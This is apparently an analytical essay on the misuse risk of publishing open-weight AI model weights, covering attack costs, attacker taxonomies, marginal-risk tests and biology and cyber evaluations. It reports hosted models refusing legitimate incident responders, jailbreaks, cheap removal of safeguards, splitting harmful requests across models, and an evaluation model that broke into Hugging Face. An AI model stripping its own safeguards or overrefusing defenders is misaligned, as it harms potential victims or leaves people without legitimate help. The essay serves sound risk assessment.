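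An attacker may have to pay for several failed runs before one succeeds. K3 completed the main range in one of ten runs within the 100-million-token limit. Northflank (2026) gives a price of $0.30 per million tokens for input that Moonshot's service has already processed and can reuse. A run that used the full limit would cost about $30 if almost all of its input were reused, and about $300 if the input were new. An automated attacker resends much of its earlier work at each step, so the lower figure is probably closer. If one run in ten succeeds, a completed attack on this undefended network would cost between $300 and $3,000. This range is rough because it rests on a single success, but an amateur could afford the lower end.

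### What a host can still prevent

Paying a host to run the model restores some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing it, because the host can monitor and ban customers as the developer could. An amateur therefore has to choose between running the model privately, which he can't afford for long, and paying less to use a host that may be monitoring him.

This protects less than hosted access to a closed model does, because the developer of a published model doesn't choose who hosts it. An attacker banned by one company can try another, perhaps in a country with laxer rules. Criminals could also host the model themselves. If a group rented the 16-GPU setup for $11,200 a week and sold access to 100 customers, it could cover the rent by charging each one $112 a week. The customers would need neither hardware nor much skill, and the group would have no reason to report them.

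Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use a published model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Like NTIA, they warn that ordinary users can run copies whose safeguards someone more skilled has removed. Because one release reaches all four groups at once, they suggest that an open-weight model may need to count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

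That qualifies its claim about well-resourced actors but doesn't quite overturn it. With an altered copy of K3, ordinary users wouldn't have to do the fine-tuning themselves, but the copy is still about 1.56 terabytes, too large for their own hardware, so they would need a host or a smaller model.

Developers and users can make smaller versions of a model mainly by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization, or by distilling the large model into a small one. Solaiman and colleagues note that one distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion weights, can run on a personal computer. But both methods can make a model worse. K3 also leaves less room for quantization than most models, since its weights already use only four bits. A smaller version undermines the reply only if it keeps the dangerous ability, and someone would have to test for that separately.

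### A barrier that falls by itself

Before a developer publishes a model, a weak attacker doesn't have the weights and may not be able to pay for the computing power to run them. Publication permanently removes the first barrier. The second remains, but the developer can no longer do much to maintain it.

Someone who downloads a published model can keep the file until he can afford to run it, whereas cheaper hardware doesn't help someone who lacks the weights of a closed model. If running the model for a week costs *C* today, his budget is *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, he has to wait log(*C*/*B*)/log(*k*) years. For the small K3 setup and a budget of $1,000, that is about three and a half years if costs halve every year, and just over one year if they fall to a tenth every year.

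Nobody knows which rate is right for K3. Competition between hosts should push prices down, because no single seller can set them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* makes this point about R1, whose price depended on the cost of renting accelerators. It also notes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount alternative to closed models, so a new open-weight model isn't always cheap. AISI's forty-five-fold difference between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro is large for models released only about five months apart, but it may partly reflect profit margins because it compares two companies' prices.

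Meanwhile, the largest published models have been growing. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion weights in January 2025, and K3 had about four times as many eighteen months later. The newest model may therefore stay too expensive for amateurs to run privately, even as each older one becomes affordable. A developer that relies on running costs to keep amateurs out should say how long it expects that to work, and whether its case for publication would still hold if a cheap host appeared the next day.

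Defenders face the same costs. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is no more likely than an amateur attacker to own 16 H200s. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. Immediate publication with safeguards did better than giving selected defenders the model first only when defenders in general used the published model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Unlike attackers, defenders can use a reputable host without hiding what they are doing. But a hospital that wants to run the model on site to keep its data in the building has to pay for the hardware, and if the price keeps amateurs from running the model privately, it may stop the hospital too.

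## The reply that ability to steal is the wrong measure

Another reply is that RAND's ranking of attackers doesn't belong in a release decision at all. The replies about theft and running costs accept the ranking and concern how much publication adds at each rank. But RAND's tiers measure how well an operation can steal weights, and nobody needs to steal a published model. The decision should depend on what people would do with the model, and skill at theft may be a poor guide to that. The ranking also leaves out everyone who would use the model for protection, and the harm attackers can already do with other tools.

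### Skill at theft and skill at harm

A microbiologist who works alone, has little money and has never hacked anything is an OC1 attacker. A gang that steals credit card numbers for a living may well be OC3. The gang is much more likely than the microbiologist to succeed in stealing a model that is good at biology, but much less likely to make a pathogen with it.

The same problem arises within a single tier. OC3 includes both an aggrieved engineer at an AI company and a terrorist organisation with its own laboratory, because stopping either one takes similar spending. A developer choosing its security can reasonably treat them alike, but someone deciding whether to publish the model needs to know which of them could use it to kill people.

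In his master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang proposes a finer description of attackers that grades each one on six attributes. Technical sophistication is skill with AI models, from typing prompts to altering weights and beyond. Prior domain knowledge is expertise in the field of the attack, such as microbiology or hacking. Organisational capacity ranges from a person working alone to an institution with more than 100 members. Operational infrastructure ranges from things anyone can get to large facilities such as high-containment laboratories. The last two are money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time, from less than a day to more than six months. Infrastructure has four grades and the other attributes have five, which gives 12,500 possible profiles, compared with RAND's five tiers.

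Zhang considers two attackers, a radicalised graduate researcher and a small criminal group. The table also includes an invented hobbyist hacker for comparison. The RAND tiers in the last row are estimates, because Zhang doesn't place his attackers on RAND's scale.

| | Graduate researcher | Hobbyist hacker (invented) | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
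| Domain knowledge | 3 of 5, in microbiology | 1 of 5, in microbiology | 2 of 5, in hacking |
| Organisation | Alone | Alone | Five people, informal leadership |
| Infrastructure | Shared university laboratory | Home computer | Rented servers and commercial hacking tools |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | Several days | One day to one week |
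| Likely RAND tier | OC1 | OC1 | OC2 or OC3 |

The researcher and the hobbyist are in the same tier, and SL1 security would probably stop both. But a model that gave good laboratory advice would be far more dangerous in the researcher's hands than in the hobbyist's, because the researcher has the training, the equipment and several months. The criminal group is better at theft than either, but would probably do less harm with such a model than the researcher.

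These grades are rough. Zhang gives the researcher a 2 for skill with AI, which means he can run a model on his own machines, but describes him as having little experience beyond consumer products. The attributes also cover only what attackers can do. They leave out how many such people exist and how many of them want to hurt anyone, and the expected harm depends on both.

Budgets, which help define RAND's tiers, are no better a guide to harm. Zhang puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $900,000 in 2026 prices, which is within OC3's budget. He puts the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo at about $69 million, a sum RAND allows only for OC5 operations. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, while Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20.

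The objection is weaker for cyberattacks. Stealing a model takes many of the same skills as breaking into a hospital's network, so RAND's ranking of attackers is a fair first guess at who would do the most damage with a model that is good at hacking. But the model may help the least skilled attackers most, by doing the parts they can't do themselves.

A mismatch between the ability to steal a model and the ability to do harm with it doesn't necessarily favour publication. The researcher is bad at stealing, so even modest security would probably have kept the model from him, whereas publication gives him access. Publication is therefore worse for security against attackers like him than their low tier suggests, though giving access to the hobbyist, who wouldn't know what to do with a biological model, is less serious.

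A developer that keeps its weights private can work out who would do serious harm with the model, then ask how well those people steal, and choose its security accordingly. Google reasoned this way when it set its biological security level. Once the weights are published, only the question of who would do serious harm still matters, and many developers have hardly answered it in public. Zhang reviewed twelve company safety policies and found that Magic describes its cyberattacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of this kind, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

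### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

RAND ranked potential thieves, so it had no reason to include defenders. But publication also gives defenders the model, and they may gain more from it than some attackers do. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report on open weights, points out that a security team can adapt a published model and run it on sensitive data without sending the data to another company. A team that wants to rehearse an attack also needs tools as good as the attackers'. NTIA cautions, however, that many developers do their most effective research on cyber defence internally.

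The most concrete recent case for defenders is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which hosted models refused to help the responders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder uploaded a rigged dataset, used it to run code on a company server, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company noticed because it uses a language model to sort its security alerts.

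According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. GLM-5.2, which the responders ran themselves, then helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

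This is good evidence that published weights can help a defender, a benefit that ranking attackers by their ability to steal a model doesn't measure. It is much weaker evidence of how large the benefit is. The hours saved are Hugging Face's own estimate, and they reflect the use of AI in general. The company's business includes distributing open models, so it is not a neutral source. It also had the hardware and engineers to run one, which a typical victim would not. One reader commented under the disclosure that Hugging Face had "a few GPUs to spend" and asked whether smaller victims could do the same.

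A provider might also be able to fix the refusals without publishing the model, by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them. Hugging Face itself says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Verified access would still require the victim to send attack data, and perhaps stolen credentials, to an outside company during an emergency, so a self-hosted model would keep some of its advantage.

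We can learn even less about attackers from the case. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know whether the intruder had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the incident had come from an evaluation of its own models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that there was no outside adversary. The intruder had neither stolen nor downloaded a model, so its success doesn't show how criminals would use published weights.

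Criminals can download GLM-5.2 too, and AISI's cost estimates suggest that even an amateur could afford to use it. Anyone who counts the Hugging Face response as a benefit of publishing the model therefore has to subtract the harm from any attacks the release makes possible.

### Marginal risk

The usual way to make this comparison is to estimate marginal risk, the harm that publishing a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step test for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names a threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the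 uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six too incomplete to establish added risk, though they do not claim that those six were wrong. They also worked through two threats themselves.

They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no known case of criminals using open models successfully. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models could run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there were already victims.

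In the image case, the people responsible often needed almost no skill or money, so a test of marginal risk can count heavily against publication even when the attackers are at the very bottom of RAND's scale. The cyber case is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and the models they had in mind could not break into networks unaided. Some published models now can in tests. Their method is still usable, but someone has to apply it again to current models.

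The US government adopted a similar approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Under its definition, a risk or benefit is marginal only if it is greater with published weights than with a closed model, greater than with other technologies (including search engines and smaller AI models), and beyond what already published models provide.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Zhang's researcher has a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous pathogen with a search engine, 5 percent with the best model already public, 6 percent with a new hosted model and its safeguards, and 9 percent with the new model's weights. Publishing the weights adds 7 percentage points compared with the search engine, 4 compared with the older public model and 3 compared with hosted access. Since all of NTIA's conditions must hold, only the 3-point increase over hosted access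 counts.

NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits. The Hugging Face response therefore supports the past decision to publish GLM-5.2, but it gives little reason to publish a stronger model now, unless defenders have work that GLM-5.2 can't do.

Commey combines the two sides in a formula, which also shows how little of the decision depends on theft. By a given date, the gains to defenders exceed the harm from publication when

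φ_D ΔC_D > φ_S ΔC_S + φ_O ΔC_O + *I*.

The letters D, S and O stand for defenders, sophisticated adversaries and opportunistic attackers. Each ΔC is the useful capability that publication adds for a group, and each φ is the good or harm the group does with one unit of that capability. *I* is the loss from being unable to take the model back. An attacker's skill at theft affects only ΔC, since a good thief might have stolen the model anyway, while skill at causing harm is part of φ.

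Commey's illustrative one-year figures give a ΔC of 0.50 for defenders, 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and about 1 for opportunistic attackers. Suppose that φ is 1 for defenders, 0.6 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.2 for opportunistic attackers, and that *I* is 0.05. The benefit of publication is then 0.50, slightly more than the harm of about 0.48. If opportunistic attackers do 0.3 of harm per unit instead of 0.2, the harm rises to about 0.58 and exceeds the benefit, even though no one's ability to steal the model has changed.

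Kapoor and colleagues warn that their test can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. NTIA did consider benefits, and concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government keep monitoring, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones.

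Later official assessments have kept the idea of marginal risk but are more cautious about using it. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that the idea helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger, but that many small increases in risk could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 edition accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Zhang cites the same edition as saying that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A United Nations scientific panel has since said that shared risk thresholds are urgently needed, but Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set any specifically for open-weight models. Their own framework assesses the attacker as one of four factors, along with the model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it and society's ability to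 withstand the harm.

### The case for keeping a single scale

RAND can fairly answer that it never offered its tiers as a measure of harm. It limits its report to protecting weights from theft and invites readers to adjust the scale if they face different threats. The objection therefore applies to people who use the tiers to judge an open-weight release.

A single order also lets a company promise to stop everyone up to a given level, such as OC3, and an outsider can understand roughly what that means. On Zhang's attributes, one attacker clearly outranks another only if he is at least as high on all six. The graduate researcher is ahead of the criminal group in domain knowledge and time but behind it on the other four, so neither outranks the other. A company couldn't make a comparable promise about the 12,500 profiles unless somebody first decided how to rank them.

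Zhang drew on RAND's tiers for several of his attributes, and he makes a good case for a shared description of attackers, though it needn't be RAND's. When two laboratories assume different attackers, he writes, each is "measuring a delta against a different zero". He compares this to the agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. A study of six such agencies found correlations between their ratings as low as 0.38, partly because the agencies rated different things.

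Marginal risk is also much harder to establish than whether a model's weights are public, which anyone can check. An analyst has to estimate what an attacker would have achieved with other tools, which nobody can observe. NTIA notes that most research examines models already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive too late to restrict it. RAND's scores also depend on judgement, but they mostly concern kinds of break-in that security specialists have investigated many times.

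The baseline also rises with each release. Suppose a rule permits a release if it adds no more than 3 percentage points to the researcher's chance of success, compared with the best model already public. Ten successive releases that each added 2 points would all pass, but together they would raise his chance by 20 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this way of judging open-weight releases a "slippery slope", because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. NTIA likewise says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

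One solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date, as OpenAI does when it measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The second release in the example would then bring the total to 4 points and fail. But a fixed baseline becomes less informative over time. If public models already add 20 points, blocking another that is no better prevents almost nothing.

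The theft scale avoids this problem, since any attacker can get a published model no matter how many others are public. But the scale also gives a published model that can only play chess the same rating as one that can design a weapon.

A regulator could use a moving baseline to estimate what each release changes and a fixed one to limit the total. Even the moving estimate should include a release's effect on other developers. If one company publishes a model that adds 2 points, and a competitor then feels free to publish one that adds another 2, the first company's decision has contributed more than 2 points.

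## What weak attackers gain from published weights

Hobbyists and lone professionals could not have stolen the weights, but most of them could already pay to use a hosted model at least as good. Hosted access is therefore the most important baseline for judging what they gain from publication. To misuse a hosted model, they would have to get past its safeguards, and publication gives them a model without those safeguards. The harm from this depends on how many attackers the safeguards would have stopped and how much the model would help those attackers.

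### How well hosted safeguards hold

A hosted model has two layers of protection against misuse. The first is the model's own refusals, which are trained into the weights. The second is outside the model and includes classifiers that screen requests and answers, rules about who may open an account, and staff who investigate suspicious customers. Published weights include only the first layer.

The safeguards around a model can matter a great deal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of an OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests in one hazardous biology test with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. Every version with the full safeguards refused them. OpenAI could still replace the model because it was on the company's own servers,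 and it then supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. If OpenAI had already published the early version, attackers could have used that weakly refusing model without the classifiers.

Other tests are less favourable to hosted models. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the network company Cisco got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88 percent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that attackers can also get useful help by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and spreading them over several models. The most promising defence in their tests was to track each customer's requests over time, which only a host can do.

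Safeguards on hosted models were probably weaker in mid-2025 than they are now. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to hosted models from that period, and 89.6 percent of the novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added extra safeguards to new models they released during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

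Let *g* be the share of weak attackers that hosted safeguards stop, and let *u* be the amount by which unguarded use of the model would raise an attacker's chance of success. If the hosted and published models are equally capable, publication raises weak attackers' average chance of success by *g* × *u*. Suppose that *u* is 2 percentage points. Publication then adds 1.8 points if the safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, but only 0.4 points if they stop one in five. Publication therefore helps weak attackers more when the hosted safeguards are better, just as it helps attackers more when the model would otherwise be harder to steal.

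The formula leaves out what happens to attackers who get past the safeguards. Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. An amateur who fools a hosted model may therefore lose access before he finishes, or attract police attention. Neither is likely to happen to someone who runs a published model on his own computer.

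### How cheaply people can remove published safeguards

A published model's refusals do little to replace the missing layer. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. She calls removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) also says people can often undo such protections cheaply, but adds that the effort varies and isn't always clear in advance.

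An amateur doesn't have to strip a model's safeguards himself, because stripped copies of popular models appear online less than three days after release. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised their models as uncensored or without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Open-weight and closed models refused about equally often in the form their developers released, but models that somebody had stripped of their safeguards failed the test every time, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. One small Meta model scored 97 out of 100 before its safeguards were removed and about 3 afterwards.

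The refusals in a popular published model therefore delay a weak attacker by a few days. But the test measured only whether a model provided what the researchers asked for, not whether the answer was right or whether a person could act on it. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite also objects that a model stripped of its refusals isn't necessarily harmful, since refusals block legitimate work too, as his company found when it investigated its own break-in. That is a good argument against banning such copies outright, but it doesn't reduce what attackers can do with them.

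Anyone who wants to know what publication gives weak attackers should therefore test the model with its refusals gone.

### What novices achieved in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe their trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) as the largest of its kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

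Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. They also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

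Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of AI could therefore be anywhere from cutting success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, though they put the chance of some benefit at about 86 percent.

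The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

With the classifiers off, participants with AI access had something close to what an attacker gets from a model without safeguards. The other group had no AI, so the trial estimates *u* relative to the internet alone rather than a hosted model with safeguards. If an amateur had a 5 percent chance of completing a task with the internet, AI access would raise it to about 7 percent by the central estimate and about 13 percent at the upper limit. Publication adds less than this increase when some attackers would have got past hosted safeguards anyway.

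In other respects, a real attacker might do worse or better than these volunteers. The volunteers didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. But 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

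Novices gained far more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices attempt eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. On many of the tasks, the models alone did better than the novices using them.

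The two studies used different people and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the most likely reason for the gap is that a model can give someone an answer without giving them the practical skill to carry it out. The laboratory trial required living cells and correct DNA, and the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials for the DNA work. This barrier may not last. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that automating laboratory work may become possible, which would let models generate experimental data and learn from it.

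### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The volunteers used hosted models, but their results can be connected to a published one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability, and then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks.

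The study's hypothetical attacker had expertise in machine learning, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. By budget, this is an OC4 operation on RAND's scale, not a weak attacker's. The result still matters for amateurs, because a capable group could post its altered model online for anyone to use.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded the model did not reach the company's High threshold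 in biology or hacking.

The volunteers in the laboratory trial could also use o3, so their results roughly indicate what an amateur would have gained from gpt-oss with its refusals removed. The gain seems to be some help with individual tasks but no visible improvement in finishing the whole job.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, since another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same extra training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* treats the same results as more worrying, noting that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on one biology test, and that the best models on that test, open and closed, were within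 five points of estimated human expert performance.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and no test of this kind can prove that a better-trained attacker wouldn't do more. But the company was right to test the model that attackers could make. The researchers also warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Biology tests of newer open-weight models

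Published models have improved since then. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after the laboratory trial ended. The volunteers therefore had weaker models than those anyone can now download. No public laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have used models from 2026.

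CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the hosted American models in the comparison, but fewer than other Chinese models. The tests measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so they show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not that its answers would help someone make a weapon.

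Guerra's team found that open-weight models were close to the frontier in ability, but she doesn't conclude that amateurs can now carry out an attack. She tells RAND that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes her as saying in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She also says that nobody can easily test the whole path from a question to an attack, so her view is an expert judgement based on tests of separate steps.

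For biology, the direct evidence shows a modest and uncertain gain for novices from models at the mid-2025 level. It doesn't show how much they would gain from the best published models of late 2026. The computer-based results and the speed at which models are improving are reasons to expect a larger gain.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 essay estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year. Those models are more capable than the ones this evidence covers.

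Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks published models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying those figures gives a little over 30,000 added expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about a third of a percentage point, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt gives two reasons to expect a higher total: the worst pandemics account for a large share of expected deaths, and one widely publicized attack might inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings.

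How much published models raise the chance of amateurs causing a pandemic depends on how high that chance already is. If the yearly probability is *b* without the models, and they multiply it by *m*, they add *b*(*m* − 1). The table shows how large *b* must be for them to add 0.1 percentage points.

| Factor *m* | Yearly chance needed without the models | Equivalent to one pandemic every |
|---|---|---|
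| 1.42, the laboratory trial's central estimate | 0.24% | 420 years |
| 2.62, its upper limit | 0.06% | 1,600 years |
| 5 | 0.025% | 4,000 years |

The first two factors come from single laboratory tasks, but an attack involves many. If each of four independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all four would become about four times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since its pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32. But Greenblatt has more capable models in mind, so a factor of 5 is compatible with the trial.

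One survey suggests that Greenblatt's estimate of the added chance could be too low. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* gives an AI-generated summary of a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent with advances in AI. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is roughly ten times Greenblatt's, but it concerns AI in general, and many of these epidemics might kill far fewer people than COVID-19 did. The experts also thought that safeguards could bring the risk almost back to its original level. If they are right, much of the danger depends on whether people can use capable models without safeguards.

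Greenblatt's comparison assumes that hosted safeguards work well. If they stopped only half of the people who would misuse a hosted model, the other half could cause much the same harm even if the weights were never published, so publication would account for about 50,000 of the 100,000 deaths. The estimate also assumes that society's defences stay roughly as they are. Greenblatt thinks that companies that make DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of capability by screening customers and orders much better.

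A reader who commented on the essay calculated that at the average rate since 1900, epidemics would kill about 2.4 million people a year in today's population, so the figure of 100,000 more deaths would be an increase of about 4 percent. The reader did not know whether this was too high or too low. Even a large change in this risk might be hard to see in the number of deaths for a long time, because most years would have no attack.

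Greenblatt doesn't think that ordinary economic benefits justify the expected harm. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that harm comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that publishing weights instead of only hosting the model would add that much to the world economy. He argues for tolerating publication because he expects open weights to reduce a larger danger, that AI takes control from people. Mainly because of that danger, he expects AI to kill about 20 percent of humanity on average across possible futures.

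Of 8.2 billion people, 20 percent is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open weights would have to reduce that danger by only about one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1 percent of humanity on average, the total is about 8 million, and open weights would have to reduce the danger by more than 1 percent. People who accept every number in the biological estimate can therefore reach opposite conclusions about publication.

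The size of the reduction is a guess in either case. Greenblatt says the benefit would be substantially smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He also acknowledges that open weights might increase the larger danger by helping more people build powerful AI. He expects publication to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research, and probably once they can speed up research into new biological weapons.

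### What published models can do in cyberattacks

In hacking, a model can do much of the work itself, so the attacker's lack of practical skill matters less than it does in a laboratory. The best recent evidence comes from a joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They had several models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack on its own in one of ten runs.

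The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone tells it to and gives it initial access to the network. An amateur would still have to get that access, and a real company might notice the intrusion. K3 was much weaker than the best models at exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

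The American models were better at the attacks, but an amateur can't easily use them for this. The institutes tested them with the surrounding safeguards switched off, while customers get versions with the safeguards on. K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards. A weak attacker is therefore choosing between K3 and a stronger model that may refuse, so K3 may be more useful to them.

GLM-5.2 refused most single requests that stated a malicious purpose, but CAISI found that it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. Weak attackers who want to hack may therefore gain from publication even before anyone removes a model's safeguards.

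Published models seem to have improved quickly at hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints, and additional training in hacking hardly helped gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system. Less than a year later, K3 completed a long attack, but the tests were different, so we can't measure the improvement exactly.

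K3's results are also more likely to understate than overstate what attackers can do with it. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Moonshot published the weights afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to train K3 further or build better tools around it.

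### Known cases of misuse

The public record contains more misuse of hosted models than of published ones. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions, and Brown and colleagues cite the case as an example of questions that reveal little individually. By contrast, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

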